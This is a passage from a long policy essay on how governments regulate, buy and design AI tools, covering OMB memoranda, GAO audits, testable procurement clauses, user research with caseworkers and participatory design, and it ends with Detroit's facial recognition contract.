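OMB's own consultation on the draft of M-24-10 was quick. The comment period lasted just under five weeks, and OMB issued the final memorandum less than five months after the draft. The consultation also dealt with one of the signatories' complaints. In the draft, OMB had told agencies that they "must consider not deploying the AI" if they received negative feedback, and the letter warned that an agency might treat any criticism as a reason to stop. OMB changed the passage so that an agency had to stop only if it concluded that the AI would do more harm than good. It is unclear whether this letter persuaded OMB, but OMB did narrow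 an overbroad requirement because it asked people about it.

A small usability test takes days or weeks, but the law can hinder other research. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OMB's approval before it asks ten or more members of the public the same questions. The signatories complained that this requirement too often stifles research with users. Usability tests often fall outside the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Customer Experience Research, Usability Testing, and the Paperwork Reduction Act*. In 2016 OIRA, OMB's regulatory office, advised that facts and opinions gathered through direct observation or unstandardised conversation during such tests do not count as "information" under its rules.

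OIRA's *PRA Usability Testing Guidance Memo* (2024), published two months after Pahlka's essay, encouraged teams unsure about other kinds of user research to check whether they needed approval. A team can therefore watch caseworkers and talk to them freely, but may have to ask permission to have them all give claimants a questionnaire. On Pahlka's theory, a cautious official is likely to say no when a team checks.

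A usability test, the quickest method, also reaches only some of the people concerned. Claimants don't operate the benefits assistant, so a test with its users would involve only caseworkers. An agency that wants to hear from claimants has to find them, explain a tool they have never seen and perhaps pay them for their time. The signatories asked OMB who would fund such payments. This takes longer than a usability test, but there is no reason to think it takes four years.

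Pahlka's argument about equity studies is stronger. After a 2021 order on racial equity, 21 of 25 agencies reported serious problems getting the data they needed for the assessments it required. She attributes much of this to older safeguards. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies can do with personal records, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to collect new ones. An agency could therefore be required to measure differences between racial groups without a practical way to learn anyone's race. OMB partly accepted the point in 2024 by focusing on data agencies already had. In M-25-21 it dropped the separate study, but impact assessments must still cover effects on civil rights.

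The Stanford RegLab letter also objected to the requirement in OMB's draft that agencies give up an AI tool if it produced significant disparities they could not reduce. The signatories argued that human decisions might be even more unequal, in which case giving up the tool would make things worse. That is right, but an agency can make the comparison only if it has measured the disparities in both, which requires the data that equity studies so often lacked.

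### Do agencies really become too cautious?

Pahlka predicts that constraints on AI will push agencies to be too cautious and use it too little. Her evidence is a set of striking cases that she or her colleagues came across, which show that the cascade can happen but not how often it does. Much of what she wrote about AI in 2024 was a forecast.

The record since then is mixed. The hiring tools fit her prediction, and perhaps so do the extensions that the Department of Veterans Affairs took for almost all its riskier uses. The Department of Justice does not. The cascade would have led it to write too much about its risks, but it wrote "None" for every working system it had to assess. Common rules also do not seem to have stopped agencies from adopting AI. Agencies reported about twice as many uses for 2025 as for 2024, although some of the increase may come from better reporting.

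GAO's audits also suggest that agencies often ignore requirements. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies to help them fully meet the federal AI requirements of the time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Pahlka could still be right, because the same rules could overburden the people building a tool and still fail to bind their department. A team that needs ten signatures to launch its software has to satisfy every approver, while an agency that owes OMB a plan may be able to send it late or never.

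Pahlka writes that "we need constraints on the use of AI," and she thinks loosening them too far would be neither practical nor desirable. She would rather give agencies the skills to use their own judgement, and have Congress ask them which constraints get in their way. She compares two recent projects that, as far as she knows, did not use AI. The Internal Revenue Service assembled an in-house team and built a tax-filing tool that 90 per cent of surveyed users rated excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts and botched its new student-aid form, at one point losing track of 70,000 emails with proof of parents' income. Two projects prove little, but both agencies worked under federal rules, and the tax team still built a tool people liked.

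### Ninety-four requirements

In the same 2025 audit, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three pieces of guidance. The requirements either applied across the government or had government-wide implications. GAO also counted ten executive-branch groups that help oversee or advise on federal AI. FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says* described an "onslaught" of requirements facing agencies.

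Most of the 94 requirements may have little to do with any particular tool, so their number alone doesn't prove overbreadth. GAO summarises them in 28 lines, of which only nine apply to federal agencies in general. The rest apply to particular bodies. For example, the National Science Foundation has to review a scholarship programme, and the General Services Administration has to run an AI centre of excellence. Even the nine are mostly about the agency as a whole, which must have a chief AI officer, publish a strategy and list its uses of AI every year, and a team that builds a summariser won't have to do any of those things itself.

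Counting requirements also cannot show whether any of them is too broad or too vague. Someone has to compare each requirement with the systems it covers and ask whether anyone could test it. A single requirement to check every AI system for racial bias, including systems that control boilers, would be overbroad, while 94 narrow, testable requirements would not be. GAO counted over 100 requirements in Biden's 2023 order, and when President Trump rescinded it, the total fell but the remaining requirements became no more precise. The total also depends on how one divides up the text.

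The number is more relevant to Pahlka's complaint that mandates pile up. Someone has to carry out each requirement and report on it, and she thinks agencies already have far too few technologists relative to lawyers and compliance officers. But showing that the 94 requirements are a heavy burden would take data on the hours they consume, which GAO did not set out to measure.

### Requirements a supplier can fail

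Requirements for a tool are worse when the people writing them understand the purchase better than the work. Pahlka spent the summer of 2020 at California's unemployment agency, where the pandemic had overwhelmed the computer systems. A handful of its 5,000 staff understood individual parts of those systems, and nobody understood how the parts worked together. But many people understood the request for proposals for a replacement, which the agency had been working on for eleven years. Pahlka writes that when officials like these wonder what they might use AI for, most ask their suppliers.

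Suppliers also fill the gaps that vague wording leaves. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that everyone endorses principles such as transparency and human oversight, but buyers rarely turn them into terms they can test. The supplier then decides how staff will see, question and overrule the tool's output. They base this argument on earlier research and did not examine a sample of tenders themselves. They propose a taxonomy of five "dimensions" that a public buyer should specify. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for the benefits assistant.

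| Dimension | What the buyer should specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | What the tool must explain, to whom and when | The caseworker can see which page each statement came from |
| Human oversight and control | Where a person must confirm, how to override or switch off the tool, and who may do so | The caseworker can reject a summary without asking her manager |
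| User competence and cognitive load | Training, clear warnings and limits on mental effort under time pressure | A new recruit can tell when a page was too faint for the tool to read |
| Accountability and traceability | Records of inputs, outputs, versions and who did what | An auditor can retrieve the summary the caseworker saw on the day |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | Limits on learning in use, and notice and approval of updates | The supplier cannot change the model without the agency's approval |

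For each dimension, the buyer turns an ethical principle into a requirement for how people and the tool interact, then turns that requirement into a contract clause. The clause can set a minimum that every bid must meet, give the agency a way to compare bids, or specify how the agency will test the tool before accepting it.

Abbasi and colleagues give an example for a case-handling system. The principle that people should stay in control of decisions leads to a requirement that staff can overrule the tool and that others can later see what happened. In the contract, this becomes a clause under which a human operator can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing such clauses on realistic scenarios with representative users, but do not specify a test for this one.

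Suppose the benefits assistant also recommends a decision. The agency could take forty closed cases whose right answers it knows and make the tool's recommendation wrong in ten of them. Twelve caseworkers, some new and some experienced, then work through the cases at their normal pace. The supplier passes if every caseworker who wants to override a recommendation can do so without help, and if an auditor who was not present can find both the recommendation and the decision for every case. A supplier could fail this test, unlike a requirement that the tool be "accountable".

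But the supplier would also pass if the caseworkers noticed none of the ten wrong recommendations, because the clause only requires that they be able to override the tool. Abbasi and colleagues do warn of controls that are "technically present but practically unusable", for instance because staff have too little time. The agency could add a condition that caseworkers must catch at least eight of the ten errors. It would then have to justify the number eight and determine whether caseworkers missed an error because of the supplier's screen or the agency's workload.

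The clause can also become too broad. If a ministry put it into every AI contract, a postal sorting machine would have to let a clerk overrule it on each envelope. Abbasi and colleagues say their taxonomy is not meant as a checklist. The menu of 300 security controls was not meant as one either, and an official who does not know which of the five dimensions matter for a tool has the same reason as before to demand all of them.

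Abbasi and colleagues derived the dimensions from published research in four fields, including requirements engineering and public procurement. They did not interview buyers or caseworkers, and they leave empirical validation to future work. The taxonomy can therefore remind an agency to write a clause about mental effort. But the agency would have to watch a caseworker at work to learn how many warnings she will read on a busy afternoon, or how many wrong decisions she catches now without the tool.

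## The case for starting from users and interviews

Advocates of user-centred design would watch that caseworker before anyone drafted a requirement. They accept common safeguards and testable contract clauses, but warn that an agency that writes its requirements before meeting the staff may carefully test a tool against the wrong ones. They argue that many government tools fail because somebody picked the wrong problem, that staff know about exceptions no policy document records, and that people ignore or misuse a tool that does not fit their work.

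### Choosing the wrong problem

Kawakami and colleagues trace many failures of government AI to the start of a project, when someone decides what the tool should predict or produce. A developer in their study recalled that the agency's leaders had asked for a model to "find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud". The developer struggled to find out what problem the leaders wanted to solve, and suspected they simply thought it would be a "cool thing" to do. The model would have sent investigators more referrals than they could handle.

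Some invented figures show why testing would not have saved it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 900 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It classifies about 95 per cent of claims correctly, which sounds good enough to pass. But it produces 5,850 referrals, 4,950 of them about honest people, and the office has time for only 1,000 investigations a year. By talking to an investigator for an hour at the start, the designers would have learned that the office already had more suspects than it could investigate.

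Kawakami and colleagues also cite MiDAS, the fraud detector of Michigan's unemployment agency. More than 90 per cent of the cases it flagged were false alarms, which the agency discovered only after using it on hundreds of thousands of people for over two years. This example supports the argument less well. Testing cannot fix a badly chosen problem, but a test on cases with known answers would have exposed an error rate that high before launch.

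A large Canadian child welfare agency found a mismatch between a tool and its users' needs earlier, before any caseworker had to rely on the tool. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at the agency's own institute, ran language models over caseworkers' stored notes to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The models could identify gaps in the work, but they failed on cases whose course depended on a social worker's judgement, which were the cases where practitioners wanted help. The team found this by building something, so interviews alone might have missed it.

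### What staff know and the data leave out

Some of the earliest evidence on this point dates from 2016, years before civil servants had chatbots. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on machine-learning systems for public bodies in five OECD countries other than the United States, in areas such as tax, policing, prisons and child protection. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewer took notes by hand because public bodies often forbid recordings.

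Several interviewees described knowledge that was missing from their data. In one national project, software drew maps of likely crime and local intelligence officers corrected them. An officer might know that the council had just changed the locks in a building with a history of burglaries. Elsewhere, a police force's model of missing-person cases seemed to show children disappearing at ten in the evening. The pattern came from one mother, who rang whenever her child was out after ten and often rang back half an hour later to say everything was fine. Whoever answered her calls could have explained the pattern. The modeller had to remove her calls from the data by hand.

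The same force's model of human trafficking mostly predicted it at car washes, because someone in intelligence had investigated car washes after a tip-off. Caseworkers' files can bias a model in the same way. If one office records every phone call and another records none, the first will appear to have more anxious claimants.

Agencies may overlook this kind of knowledge because they don't regard it as expertise. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about social work, home healthcare and school teaching, jobs that are done mostly by women and tend to be undervalued. A summary in *Big Data & Society* (2026) lists six connected failures, including misunderstanding the workers' expertise, putting managers' needs above theirs, leaving them out of the design and forcing them to use the result. The researchers base their argument on published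 studies of three kinds of tool and on their own work with staff. They explain how one failure can lead to another, but they don't show how often that happens.

Staff who have to use a tool that doesn't suit their work find ways around it. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that users might follow a model's output only when it matched their intuition, in which case it wouldn't change their decisions. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers overrode recommendations they thought were wrong, or adjusted what they entered to influence the result. Adjusting the entries may protect a family from a bad score, but it also leaves the agency with unreliable records.

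The same tool can suit some people in an organisation and not others. The former head of a national policing strategy recalled that motorcycle officers were delighted when the software sent them from one high-risk area to the next, but that helicopter pilots resented it because they were used to deciding for themselves whether to turn left or right. A team that had interviewed only the motorcycle officers would have expected the software to succeed.

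Most of this evidence is second-hand. Veale and colleagues, whose early study supports asking users, mainly interviewed modellers and project managers and spoke to few users.

### From interview to revision

The first step is to choose whom to interview. *Learning about users and their needs* tells British teams to review what the department already has, such as call-centre data and old research, and then to interview and observe actual or likely users. Teams should concentrate on people who have trouble with the present service, and should treat suggestions from anyone who is not a user as assumptions to prove. For the invented benefits assistant, the team would interview new and experienced caseworkers from busy and quiet offices, including some who dislike the idea, as well as claimants or the advisers who help them. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that has published a toolkit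 for city agencies, advises direct contact with the people a system is most likely to affect, because this helps uncover false assumptions in the design.

The interviewer asks each caseworker about a particular file, preferably a recent and difficult one: what she opened first, where she got stuck, what she nearly missed. Asking what features she would like works less well, because she has to guess about a tool she has never used and may just name something she has seen elsewhere. A past case has details that the interviewer can follow up and sometimes check. Kawakami and colleagues used this technique with agency staff, asking each one to recall a specific decision about whether to go ahead with an AI tool and then to explain what had made it difficult.

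*Empowering Social Service with AI*, a 2025 design study, took the other approach. Researchers held 90-minute workshops with staff of two social service agencies. They demonstrated what AI did well and badly, asked "How can AI help you in your work?" and had participants quickly sketch possible tools. This collects ideas quickly, and showing AI's errors should keep the ideas realistic, but asking how AI can help takes for granted that AI is part of the answer.

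Home Office Digital's *What makes a good interview?* (2018) describes interviewing as a skill that takes long practice, and warns that poor interviews can lead a team to build the wrong thing. *Using in-depth interviews*, also British guidance, tells researchers to finish by asking for any last thoughts and explaining what will happen with the research. This explanation matters with AI because a caseworker who thinks the tool will replace her has a reason to be guarded.

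People also leave out of interviews the steps they no longer notice, so the researcher next sits beside the caseworker while she decides real claims. He might see that she reads each file from the back, where the newest letters are, or that she keeps a private list of clinics whose faxes never scan properly.

Then the team makes a prototype. The British government's *Service Standard* recommends quick, throwaway ones. The first prototype of the assistant doesn't need AI, because a researcher can summarise ten closed files by hand, in two or three layouts. If careful summaries written by a person don't help caseworkers, a model's summaries probably won't either. Later rounds have to use real output, because some needs appear only when people see what the tool produces, including its mistakes.

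In a usability test, caseworkers use the prototype to decide the ten claims while the researcher watches without helping. The researcher notes how long they take, which pages they still open and whether they catch a planted omission. The team then revises the prototype and tests it again with other caseworkers. The team should also be willing to revise the requirements, or to conclude that the caseworkers need something other than a summary.

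### One complaint, turned into a requirement

Suppose the department has tried an early version of the assistant in one office. (This example is invented.) A caseworker tells the interviewer about a claim from the previous month:

> "Everything in the summary was true. It said he'd ticked the box for walking 200 metres, and he had. I was about to refuse him. Then he rang to ask if we'd got his consultant's letter. It was on page 87, behind the bank statements, and it said he can't manage twenty."

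She suggests longer summaries, but a longer summary could still omit the letter. The team instead works out what she was trying to do and what went wrong, writes that down as the need, and checks the wording with her.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague requirement in the draft contract | "The assistant must produce accurate and useful summaries." |
| Need | "As a caseworker deciding a disability claim, I need to see any medical evidence that contradicts the claim form, and where it is, so that I don't refuse someone who qualifies." |
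| Testable requirement | "The agency will run the assistant on 200 closed files that the supplier has not seen, each with one medical document that contradicts the claim form. In at least 190 files, the summary must report the contradiction and give the correct page." |

The summary that nearly led to the man losing his benefit counts as a failure under the new wording, but the supplier could have defended it under the draft wording because every statement in it was accurate.

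The team needs a reason for setting the pass mark at 190. It could give similar files to caseworkers without the assistant and count the contradictions they find. If they find 180 out of 200, a tool has to do better than the caseworkers to pass. If they find 198, the agency could accept a tool that does worse than its own staff.

A larger test is also less likely to overrate a tool by luck. A tool that really finds only 90 per cent of contradictions has about a 39 per cent chance of scoring at least 19 out of 20, but only about a 1 per cent chance of scoring at least 190 out of 200. Someone would have to find 200 suitable files for the larger test, and successful appeals would be a good place to look.

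An assistant that reported a contradiction in every file could still pass this requirement. The team therefore adds 200 files without contradictions and allows at most ten false alarms. It might also require the assistant to list the pages it could not read. All this work covers a single need, so the team can do it only for the few needs that matter most.

The caseworker knew about the problem with the letter only because the claimant rang. She can't tell an interviewer about omissions that nobody rang about, however good the questions are.

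### A way to decide not to build

An agency that consults the people concerned early enough can still decide not to build a tool. Kawakami and colleagues designed the Situate AI Guidebook for this stage. Most toolkits for responsible AI are meant for use after someone has decided to build the tool, so they can improve it only without changing the basic idea. The guidebook starts with whether to build it at all.

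The participants were seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. They took part in 25 sessions between November 2022 and June 2023. Four of the sessions were in small groups. Agency staff each spent about 90 minutes on an interview and a design exercise, while advocates spent about an hour on the exercise alone.

In the exercise, each participant chose one of three situations: thinking up new algorithms, deciding whether to develop a particular one, or deciding whether to adopt one that others already used. The participant then proposed questions that an agency ought to discuss, and a researcher put them on a shared online board. Participants saw and commented on earlier participants' questions only after proposing their own, so that the earlier questions would not influence them. The researchers merged duplicate questions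 between sessions and sorted the final 132 into four groups.

| Group | Questions | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists, and that technology could help? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
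| Organisational governance | 24 | Who will really monitor the tool, and how does that team compare with the ideal one? |

An agency would use the questions in four stages. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the people who should discuss them. The group meets and works through a selection, since the 52 questions on goals are too many for one workshop (the guidebook recommends 19). The facilitator then writes a report with the group's recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any remaining tasks. Finally, the agency publishes the report, invites comments and announces what it will do about them.

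The group can recommend stopping, and it makes its recommendation before the agency has spent much money on the idea, when stopping is easiest. Its members do not have to agree. Kawakami and colleagues had planned to require consensus, but participants told them it was impractical and unnecessary. A leader who is set on the tool will at least have seen the written counter-arguments, but the guidebook gives the group no power to stop that leader.

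Frontline workers disagreed about how to take part. One wanted attendance made compulsory, because busy colleagues would skip the workshop and those who came might not be typical. Some preferred to meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing, since many social workers avoid confrontation. Community advocates wanted seats in the workshops too, but the researchers designed the current version for discussions among agency staff.

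It is unclear whether the guidebook works. The participating agencies were interested in pilots, but as of early 2026, Kawakami's list of publications included no study of the guidebook in use, and in late 2025 the project's web page still described version 1 as a work in progress. The nearest evidence comes from companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that some practitioners credited Google's People + AI Guidebook with revealing overlooked risks to customers, but many others had never used such tools or even heard of them. Saxena and colleagues see limited evidence that participatory design in general leads to responsible AI.

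### What British guidance asks for

The British government's guidance includes much of this method, starting with the first point of the *Service Standard*, "Understand users and their needs". *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* applies the idea to AI: "Only use AI technology if there's an evidenced user need for it." Teams are to try different solutions in the "alpha" phase, before they build the real service, and to remember that older technology might work better. A search box, or a rule that clerks file medical evidence at the front, might serve the caseworker with the missing letter just as well.

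A team is more likely to notice such alternatives if it describes the need without naming a solution. *Learning about users and their needs* gives the example of a user who needs a reminder, not an email or a letter. The Department for Education's *Understand users and their needs* adds that the most obvious problem isn't always the one to solve.

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* sets out ten principles for all civil servants. Its section on building AI covers how to tell whether AI is the right tool, which uses to avoid and how to do user research on AI, according to GDS's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025). A companion guide, *The People Factor*, covers tools that a department is about to roll out widely. It tells teams to map how users will come across the tool, find out what might stop them from using it, and fit it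 into their existing work. GDS also planned an April 2026 update to the playbook's section on buying AI, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*. That section matters more than the advice on building for the many tools that agencies buy.

The British rule on "evidenced user need" applies before a team has chosen its technology. Most agencies would not think of offering the American option to comment that early. But the British rule is itself a government-wide requirement, and a team can satisfy it on paper. A manager who has already decided on a chatbot can easily find a caseworker who would like quicker answers. GDS had a similar starting point for its own user research on AI, which it said it had carried out "to help ramp up AI adoption" in the public sector (GDS, 2025). Such research can show why people don't use AI, but it is less likely to show that they need something else.

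### Few people and old habits

A team that interviews eight of a department's 5,000 caseworkers can find most of the common problems, although critics point out that interviews reach very few people. If 30 per cent of caseworkers have a certain problem, the chance that eight picked at random all lack it is 0.7 to the power of eight, or about 6 per cent. The team therefore has about a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it, provided that people who have the problem mention it. If only 2 per cent have the problem, the chance drops to about 15 per cent. The team will miss most rare problems, and it can't establish from eight interviews how common any problem is. For that, it needs a survey or the department's own records.

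Caseworkers do better than these figures suggest, because each has handled hundreds of claims, while eight claimants have experience of perhaps eight claims between them. A fault that affects 2 per cent of files will have come up about ten times for a caseworker who has read 500, but she can report it only if she noticed it.

A more serious weakness is that teams rarely pick people at random. They talk to whoever the manager can spare, or whoever likes new technology. The guidebook study has the same limitation. Kawakami and colleagues contacted 19 agencies, and the four that took part were probably more interested in careful deliberation than most. The researchers also had to recruit social work students with field experience to get enough frontline workers. Interviewing more of the same sort of volunteers would not fix this, so a team has to seek out the sceptics and the people who struggle.

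The other objection is that people describe their habits and call them needs. Veale and colleagues found examples of this. The head of analytics at a tax agency said that people lost faith in a model if it left out the warning signs they favoured, even before they had looked at its results. In another project, police users were disappointed that the crime maps looked much like the ones they already drew with analysts, and overlooked the several days of work the software saved. A team that turned these reactions into requirements would have added pointless indicators to the tax model and asked for more surprising maps.

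The "so that" in a British user need can help the team tell needs from habits. If a caseworker wants the summary to follow the order of the old paper form, the interviewer asks why. "We've always done it that way" suggests a habit, while "The form puts the appeal deadline first, and I missed two deadlines last year" suggests a need. But people are good at inventing reasons for what they already do, so the team should test the answer. It can give caseworkers summaries in both orders, let them practise with each for a few days, and then count missed deadlines. If the number is the same either way, the old order was probably a habit.

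Teams can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real need as a habit. The helicopter pilots may have resented the software because they liked to choose their own route, or because they knew something about flying that it left out. The person who told Veale and colleagues about the pilots blamed their loss of flexibility, but that person had led the strategy under which they were supposed to follow directions. To find out who was right, someone would have had to ask a pilot about a particular flight when the software directed them left and they wanted to go right.

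## The case for giving affected people power over the decision

Somebody could have asked the pilot about that flight, found that he was right, and still left the software unchanged. Advocates of participation think even well-conducted interviews can't fix this, because the agency still decides whom to ask, which answers count as needs, and whether to have the tool at all. A claimant can say she wants no software reading her medical records, but the agency sent the interviewer to find out how the summaries should look. Advocates would therefore give claimants some power over the decision itself.

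### Being consulted and sharing the decision

An agency consults people when it listens to them but can ignore what they say. It shares a decision with them when it needs their agreement to go ahead, or when they hold enough votes to change the result. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) places four "modes of participation" on a scale from consulting people to sharing the decision with them. The right-hand column below applies these modes to the hypothetical benefits assistant.

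| Mode | What participants do | With the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Claimants rank three layouts for the summary |
| Include | Discuss options that others drew up | Claimants debate which documents the assistant should summarise |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Claimants and caseworkers draft requirements, and the agency picks some of them |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Claimants help to set the agenda and can vote the assistant down |

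Delgado and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how much power participants will have, but they don't argue that every project should aim for the bottom row. They also reject the common defence that any participation is better than none, because a token exercise can take the place of a real one.

People have most power when they control something the other side needs. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in New Zealand in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition or a spelling checker. They kept the recordings from companies because they wanted Māori to build any such tools and to be the main beneficiaries. A benefits claimant has no such leverage, because the agency already holds his file and he can't withhold his medical records without risking his claim.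 Any power he gets over the assistant has to come from a law or from an organisation strong enough to bargain for him, as the unions did in the Scandinavian projects.

### What participants could change in 80 projects

Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for projects that used participatory methods to design AI. They found 80 papers and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them.

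All 80 projects involved people in designing the user interface, such as the way a tool explains its output. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, for instance by choosing how high a score must be to trigger an action. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects. One interviewee's method was to "just talk to some of your friends". In 68 projects, the team collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those teams consulted people only once. Community members stayed involved from beginning to end in three projects.

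Participants could not rule out AI in any of the 80 projects. But Delgado and colleagues were looking for AI projects, and one that its participants had stopped would probably not have been published as a paper about designing AI, so the finding is less damning than it seems. The sample is also published research from universities, companies and public bodies, which makes it better evidence of what researchers call "participatory" than of how governments buy tools.

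Some teams had teachers stand in for children and actors stand in for patients. Other teams asked people to train a model of their own preferences, which would then vote in their place. One researcher who tried this found that many participants' priorities had changed by the end of the training, and compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target".

Later reviews mostly agree that participants get little control. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a 2023 review that used Arnstein's ladder and found that most projects informed or consulted people. *The Right to AI* (2025) looks at nine well-known projects and finds that many shared knowledge more than power. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines 37 projects and finds that researchers usually did the recruiting, and mostly recruited a tool's users or the workers who supply and label its data. One team that built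 a tool for healthcare workers left out the patients. Some of the 37 projects came from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues, so the findings aren't fully independent of those reviews.

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) found slightly better participation in its review of 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore new technology. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, 21 of the studies consulted people and 17 collaborated with them. But sharing control over an imagined future is easier than sharing control over a tool that an agency wants to launch by a set date.

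The atlas of 131 projects in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and Mushkani warns against using its counts to estimate how common anything is. This selection may explain why people helped define the problem in 85 of the projects, while almost all the projects in the 2023 review kept that stage to themselves. Communities led 39 of the projects in the atlas. Mushkani classed only three as "co-governance", probably the closest category to an agency sharing its decision with the people affected.

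### Legitimacy without influence

Participation without power can do harm by making a decision look fairer than it was. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of this "participation washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. In their example from city planning, some cities began to require workshops with residents before approving a building project, but the workshops can turn into a performance in which experts hold the meeting and ignore the recommendations. The same could happen if OMB restored its 2024 duty to consult affected communities, since an agency could meet that duty by holding meetings without changing anything.

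Birhane and colleagues go back further, to British rule in Africa in the 1920s. Colonial officials governed through local chiefs, then cited the chiefs' participation to claim legitimacy. A modern agency can get a milder version of this benefit without intending to mislead anyone. If it has held six meetings about the benefits assistant, it can truthfully tell a journalist or a legislator that it consulted claimants, even if most of them opposed the tool. The opponents may then be worse off than if they had stayed at home, because their attendance supports the agency's claim.

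Neither paper measures how often this happens; both argue from history and selected examples. Consultation sometimes does change a plan, as in Arnstein's Denver case. The warning applies most strongly to treating attendance at a meeting as agreement. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that people who join after an agency has fixed its objectives and data have little power to change the basic choices. It recommends that cities involve residents in commissioning and procurement.

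### The legibility trap

Critics have complained about token participation since the 1960s, but agencies still practice it. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way agencies keep records. They borrow the idea of "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the people and places they govern into categories that officials can count and compare. An agency that wants credit for consulting people has to document the consultation, so it records attendance, sorts comments under headings and files a report.

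Suppose the benefits agency gives its interviewers a form with headings for layout, length and wording. An interviewer can use it to record that a claimant wants shorter summaries. But if a claimant says the agency shouldn't give software access to his medical history, no heading fits, so the interviewer records this under "other" or as a "privacy concern". The final report charts the preferred lengths but doesn't mention that anyone wanted the project stopped. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They expect it wherever an agency has to account for itself through documents, sets its categories before it meets anyone, and leaves no room in them for the strongest objections. A kinder or more skilful interviewer would not help, because the headings were set before the interview.

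Pandey and Saxena tested the idea on 22 documents from three American cases. Seven concern facial recognition in Detroit, seven concern surveillance technology in Oakland, California, and eight concern a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Families do not appear as participants in any of the Allegheny County documents. Most of the 22 are official papers such as contracts, policies, ordinances and evaluations. For each case, the researchers added a document from a community group to compare what people had asked for with what officials wrote.

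They coded every document in five ways. A hypothetical example illustrates the codes. A claimants' group asks the department to abandon the assistant, and an appendix to the benefits agency's report then says, "The department engaged widely with stakeholders, whose concerns informed an evidence-based decision to proceed."

| Code | What the researchers look for | In the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
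| Voice representation | Whether officials quote, paraphrase, count or omit people | Only the department speaks |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed | A demand to stop has become "concerns" |
| Decision language | How officials justify the decision | "Evidence-based", with no reply to the objection |
| Structural position | Where people's views appear | In an appendix |
| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the document leaves out | The demand to abandon the assistant |

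Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed before discussion. This omission matters most for the last code, because deciding what a document should have included takes judgement.

### Detroit

Detroit's police acquired facial recognition software in 2017 under a three-year, $1 million contract with DataWorks Plus. They used it with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Pandey and Saxena write that the police signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. A report by the local television station WXYZ, *Detroit City Council to vote to renew DPD's facial recognition contract*, describes the contract as "first approved in July 2017" but doesn't name who approved it. The contract became public in May 2019, when the city released a copy in response to a records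 request, according to MuckRock, a news site that specialises in such requests.

By the time the contract ran out in July 2020, the software had led to the wrongful arrest of at least two Black men. Police had accused one of them, Robert Williams, of stealing watches after showing a security guard his driving licence photograph. FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software* reported that the council delayed its vote on an extension to allow more discussion with residents. Meanwhile, the police chief admitted in a public meeting that "96 percent of the time it would misidentify", but said the software was only an investigative aid and that trained analysts checked its results.

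About 30 people spoke against Detroit's facial recognition software at a public hearing, according to *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* (Ikonomova, 2020). One of them, the activist Tawana Petty, told the council that the city had used the technology against Black residents although it was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". Councillor James Tate replied that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available". On 29 September 2020 the council voted six to three to extend the contract for two years, at a cost of about $220,000.

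Pandey and Saxena see the trap in this exchange. Petty was describing how a majority-Black city treats its residents. On their reading, the council reduced her statement to a preference about police tools, which it could weigh against the preference of crime victims and judge less important. They write that the council's deliberation "does not engage Petty's statement".

The evidence for that is thin. Their record of the meeting is a news story from a radio station, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*, rather than the council's minutes, and a short news story leaves out most of what councillors say. Another report, Vice's *Detroit extends contract of facial recognition program that doesn't work*, quotes Councillor Raquel Castaneda-Lopez, who voted no and called racial bias "one of the fundamental flaws" of the technology. Tate mentioned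 the chief's 96 per cent figure and still voted yes. The objection had therefore reached the council. The contract passed by six votes to three, and the majority could have approved it however carefully anyone recorded Petty's words. Detroit is good evidence that opponents lacked power, but weaker evidence that they lost because of paperwork.

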